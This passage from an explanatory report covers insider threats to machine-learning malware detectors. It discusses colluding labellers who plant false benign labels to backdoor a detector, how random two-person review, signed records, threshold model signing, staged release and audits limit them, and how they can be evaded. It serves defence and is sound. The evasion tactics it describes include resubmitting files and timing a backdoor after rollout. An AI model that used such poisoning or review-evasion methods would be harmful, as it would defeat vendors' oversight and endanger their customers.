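Vetting examines a person's past and can miss problems even there. DigitalMint ran background checks on a negotiator who was already involved in crime. Gardner and colleagues recommend that companies using cloud services confirm that the provider repeats its credit checks and investigations, since an employee's circumstances may change. This advice applies directly to vendors that rent hardware for training. Repeated checks of a vendor's own staff are intrusive, and would be easier to justify for the few people who can sign a release than for every analyst.

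Activity monitoring works best when misuse looks different from normal work, such as when an administrator edits the label database directly or a trainer deletes a record of a discarded run. A colluding labeller's activity would look routine, as the HackerOne employee's did.

The records also need protection from the people whose actions they document. Gardner and colleagues report that insiders have altered change logs to hide their actions or implicate someone else. NIST's explanation of separation of duties includes the rule that whoever administers access should not also administer the audit functions. Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION* reproduces a related control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

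Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a small company may not have enough people to separate all of these duties. With three engineers, one could label data, another train the model, and the third hold the test files and approve releases. With two, the company would probably have to pay an outside firm to check labels or repeat the training.

### Two-person approval when staff collude

Colleagues sometimes commit crimes together. Gardner and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle department who worked with three accomplices for more than five years. They issued over 1,000 fraudulent driving licences for $800 to $1,600 each. The insiders falsified the department's records to show that each applicant had surrendered a licence from another state, so the paperwork appeared to be in order. Investigators caught them by watching the office.

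A policy that requires two people to approve a label change protects better against collusion if software picks the second person at random than if the labeller does. Suppose a vendor has 20 labellers, two of whom collude, and a second labeller has to confirm every change from malicious to benign. If one colluder mislabels a file and software picks the reviewer at random from the other 19, the accomplice gets the file one time in 19, or 5.3% of the time. If labellers pick their own reviewers, the colluder can send every mislabelled file to the accomplice.

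With c colluders among n staff, the chance that a random reviewer is an accomplice is:

(c − 1) / (n − 1)

An outside party who wanted a better than even chance would have to recruit 11 of the 20 labellers, and any of the people it approached could report the offer.

Honest reviewers also let false labels through by mistake. If an honest reviewer rejects a share s of them, the chance that a false label passes a random review is:

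1/19 + (18/19) × (1 − s)

| Share of false labels that honest reviewers reject | Chance of passing a random reviewer | Chance of passing a reviewer the labeller chose |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 100% |
| 50% | 53% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 100% |

Once reviewers are chosen at random, careless reviewing lets through more false labels than an accomplice among the reviewers does. If honest reviewers reject half of the false labels, the accomplice raises a false label's chance of passing only from 50% to 53%.

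The number of separate reviews also matters. An insider who enters 64 false labels one at a time can expect honest reviewers in the middle row to reject about 30 of them, which should attract attention. But if one decision covers all 64 files, the insider has a 53% chance of getting every false label through. Group decisions should therefore have a second reviewer. If two randomly chosen reviewers must both approve, the chance falls to about 28%, provided that honest reviewers make mistakes independently.

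Random assignment of reviewers gives less protection when few people are eligible to review a file or when labellers can resubmit files. If only four of the 20 labellers understand Android malware and two of them are colluding, each will review about a third of the other's Android files. If the two are alone on a night shift, each will review all of the other's files. Even with all 20 labellers eligible, one who can withdraw and resubmit a file has a slightly better than even chance of reaching an accomplice within 13 attempts, so the software should keep the first reviewer attached to the file. Whoever maintains that software must also be trusted, because they could change the assignments.

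myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, a copy of NIST's entry on two-person approval, suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation prevents two people from becoming a permanent pair. A published rota has a weakness, though, because a labeller can hold a file back until the accomplice's week. Drawing a new reviewer for each file avoids this.

### Managers, rubber stamps and emergencies

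Two approvers may not be independent even if neither is dishonest. If both report to a manager whose bonus depends on shipping the update, that manager can get both approvals with one instruction. At least one approver should report to someone outside the product team, such as the head of customer support or internal security. That approver also needs authority to stop a release without asking the product team's manager.

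Reviewers probably approve changes without checking them more often than they collude. Properly rechecking the 2,000 changed labels in the earlier example would take 1,000 hours. If the vendor allows two minutes per file, the job takes 67 hours, but the reviewer can do little more than read the first labeller's reasons. The vendor would do better to have fewer files reviewed properly and leave the others out of the update. It can measure how carefully people review by planting labels it knows are false, and can look into reviewers who approve files faster than anyone could examine them.

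Emergencies create pressure to skip the second person's approval. In its entry on dual authorisation, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring it when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. At a security company, if the detector starts deleting a driver that hospital computers need, the on-call engineer has to be able to stop it without waiting for a second person.

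That engineer needs the power to undo a release but not to make a new one. The company could let one person return customers to a version that two people have already approved, or suspend one detection for 24 hours. A second person would then have to confirm the change before it became permanent. The time limit matters because an insider could use these emergency powers to return customers to an old detector that misses an accomplice's new malware.

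An emergency exception should also stay out of the training data until someone has reviewed it. The product can stop blocking a file immediately without labeling it benign in the data used to train future detectors. If the same database entry controls both blocking and labeling, a hasty override becomes a training label before anyone has reviewed it.

### Following an update from data to customer

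Separate duties are hard to enforce if someone can replace the data or the model between two people's work. To address this problem for training data, *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if the data changes. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one.

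A vendor's hash has to cover the labels as well as the files. If an insider changes one file's label from malicious to benign, the file and its hash stay the same, but a hash of the whole list of 64,000 files and their labels would change.

A hash alone doesn't stop an insider who can alter the data and then store a new hash. The NSA therefore advises that whoever revises the data should sign the revision. It also recommends keeping a permanent record of data changes, like the one a vendor needs for labels. The training system should check the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, the vendor should abort the run and audit the whole database.

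A signature does not make a label true, because a labeller can mark malware as benign and still validly sign the entry. The NSA makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed records of where a piece of media came from and how people have edited it. These records give context, but on their own they do not show whether the content is true. For a vendor, the signature is mainly useful later, when investigators want to know which account set the label.

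The next record covers the training run and should list the hashes of the data, the code and the resulting model, along with the settings and the random numbers. NIST considers defending against someone who controls the training code or settings a hard, open problem. The randomness in training makes it difficult to verify that a run was done honestly. NIST cites an attack that makes the model worse on chosen classes by manipulating only this randomness, which is another reason for someone other than the person running the training to supply the random numbers.

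The training system should write this record itself, because a dishonest trainer could write a false one. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades such records for ordinary software. Its first build level requires only that a record exist. The second requires the service that builds the software to sign the record, and the third also requires that service to keep the signing key out of reach of the people whose software it builds. Version 1.2 added levels for source code, the highest of which requires two-person review. To apply SLSA to a detector, a vendor would have to treat a training run as a build and the labels as source code. Treating labels as source code is reasonable, since changing a label can alter the product as much as changing a line of code.

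Repeating a training run from its recorded inputs tests whether the record is accurate. If the software is fully repeatable, an accurate record will produce a model with the same hash as the original, and that match is conclusive. Otherwise, a colleague has to judge whether the difference between the two models is small enough to be chance.

Signing the finished model protects it on the way to customers. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing project in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so a recipient can detect any later change and check who signed. A customer's copy of the product should reject any model without a valid signature.

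If one person holds the signing key, that person can release anything. A vendor can instead divide the power to sign among n people and require any k of them to cooperate to release a model. Any n − k + 1 of them can then block a release by refusing. With five holders and a requirement of three, two colluders can neither release a model nor block one, but with a requirement of two, they can release any model they choose.

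Requiring three of five holders instead of two makes releases slower. If each holder has an 80% chance of being reachable on a weekend, the vendor can gather three of them 94% of the time and two 99% of the time. The holders also need to read the model's test report to decide whether the model should ship, because seeing only its hash lets them confirm only that it matches the hash in the report.

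| Record or step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of files and labels | Nobody has changed the data since the vendor computed the hash | Whether the labels were right at that time |
| Signed label change | Which account made the change | Whether the account's owner was honest, or even made the change |
| Signed training record | Which data, code and settings the training system reports | Whether someone had already poisoned the data |
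| Repeated training run | The recorded inputs really produce this model | The same |
| Model signature from several people | Customers received the model that those people approved | Whether the model has a backdoor |

### The CrowdStrike outage and staged release

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident, but it shows how far a single update can reach. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a file of rules for recognising attacks that abuse communication between Windows programs. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules all accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there. The program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

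Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reported that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

CrowdStrike's AI models ship with the main program, which follows a separate release process, so the faulty file was not a trained model. The failure is still relevant to approvals because several checks passed, each relying on an assumption that hid the error. The automated validator compared new rules with a definition file that specified 21 inputs, and the test rules accepted any value in the last position. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, staff also relied on the validator and on the success of earlier releases. Two people who approve a detector after reading the same test report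 could miss an error in much the same way.

After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged release for these files. A new file goes first to a small test group, then to larger and larger groups of customers. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data from the machines, and it withdraws the file if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose where and when they receive such updates. If the July file had gone first to a random 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone stopped the release, which would still have been a serious incident.

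CrowdStrike says staged rollouts should limit crashes, surges in false positives and performance problems, all of which show up during ordinary computer use. A dormant backdoor causes none of these, so a backdoored detector would be almost as likely as a clean one to pass every stage. Passing is therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor, however many machines take part or however long the vendor waits. An attacker who knows the schedule can wait to use the backdoor until the last group has the update.

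Monitoring after release can also miss an insider's backdoor, which may cause no visible change in the model's performance. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in performance probably come from drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones more likely come from an attacker, which is a reasonable guide to sabotage. The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but this did not weaken the backdoor in the earlier counting example.

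Staging can even create an opportunity for an insider. A system that sends different versions to different customers can also send one customer a special version, or leave that customer on an old one. The US government had a similar worry that Kaspersky might withhold signatures. The vendor can assign customers to groups at random and publish the hash of every released model. A customer can then check that its copy is one that everybody else receives. Customers who choose to wait for updates go longer without protection against new malware.

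Staged release works only if the vendor can go back to an earlier version. Gardner and colleagues describe insiders who sabotaged backups to make an attack more damaging, and recommend that different people make the backups and restore them. They also advise testing whether the organisation can restore its data from a random past date, announced only when the test begins. A vendor could run this test with an old detector and the data used to train it. If the vendor retrains monthly and a labeller has been entering false labels for six months, the last six versions are suspect, and restoring the previous day's backup would not remove the false labels.

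### What outside audits cover

An outside auditor can check controls that colluding managers might ignore, but only within the agreed scope. Kaspersky has commissioned several SOC 2 audits, which follow criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Kaspersky says the audits cover the controls that protect the development and release of its antivirus databases from unauthorised changes. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

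Such an audit gives useful assurance against someone who breaks into the release system, or an engineer who bypasses it. It gives much less assurance against a dishonest labeller, whose false labels count as authorised changes because labellers have permission to make them. A company could therefore pass the audit while the attack was under way.

After the outage, CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its program's code for security and quality, and announced an independent review of its process from development to release. Those reviews suited that failure, but they would not necessarily include checking training-data labels.

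For this threat, an auditor would need to sample the label record without the vendor's help and have independent experts relabel the files. The auditor could also choose a past release at random and ask for its training run to be repeated from the stored data. Such an audit would offer some protection even if management had ordered the backdoor, as long as management could not choose the sample.

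Companies that license an engine can ask for written assurances instead. The NSA recommends that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier can sign it honestly without knowing that one of its labellers is entering false labels. A right to audit the supplier and a promise that it will report any suspected insider are more useful to the buyer.

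### Responding to a suspected insider

The vendor must respond before anyone knows whether the suspicion is right. It should stop releases that depend on the disputed labels, preserve copies of the label record, the training records and the models, and suspend the person's access to the systems concerned. Speed matters, as it did when CrowdStrike cut off its insider's access in 2025. Customers still need protection against new malware, so the vendor may have to keep shipping hand-written signatures while the detector stays frozen.

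Investigators then list everything the suspect decided, including group verdicts and changes to labelling rules, and identify every released model trained on those decisions. They also work backwards from a malicious file that went undetected. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a finished model to the training files responsible. It requires a known attack, so it is more useful after a customer has reported an infection than after a tip about a bribe.

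If an analyst decides the labels for 40 files a day over 250 days, rechecking all 10,000 labels at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours. If one in ten of those labels was a change from malicious to benign, the vendor could check those 1,000 first, in 500 hours, and leave the other 9,000 out of the next training run.

Removing one person's labels may not be enough to repair the detector. An outside partner may have submitted benign files with the same trigger, which honest colleagues would have correctly labelled as benign. The investigators should therefore look for the trigger in everybody's files. The vendor can then retrain from a detector that predates the first suspect label, using independently checked data. Until that is done, the best stopgap is probably to run both the old detector, which misses recent malware, and the current one, which may have a backdoor, and block whatever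 either one flags, despite the extra false alarms.

Customers need to know which versions were affected and for how long. A repaired detector will block new copies of the malware, but some copies may already be on customers' machines, so the vendor should ask customers to scan their machines again. It should normally distribute the repair before it publishes details of the trigger, because anyone could use the trigger against a customer who still has the old version. If the false verdicts reached a shared service such as VirusTotal, other vendors need a warning because they may have trained on those verdicts. Lawyers must decide when to involve the police and what the law requires the company to report.

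Investigating a suspected insider is too much for the labelling team's manager, who may also be involved. In January 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on assembling insider-threat teams from several disciplines, according to Inside Privacy. For a case like this, the team would need someone from human resources, a lawyer, a security investigator and a malware analyst from outside the suspect's group. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA updated its wider guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, adding material on access control and the risks when employees leave on bad terms.

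Fair treatment also makes the inquiry more accurate. A signed label change identifies an account, but someone else may have stolen the password or altered the log. While the facts are uncertain, paid leave protects the company as well as dismissal would, and it keeps the employee available to explain why a strange label made sense at the time. Investigators should share the employee's name with only a small group.

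If the inquiry clears the labeller, the company should restore their access and tell everyone who knew about the suspicion that the labeller was cleared. Analysts who fear losing their jobs over an honest mistake will probably start copying the antivirus engines' verdicts instead of catching the engines' errors, which is what the company employs them to do.
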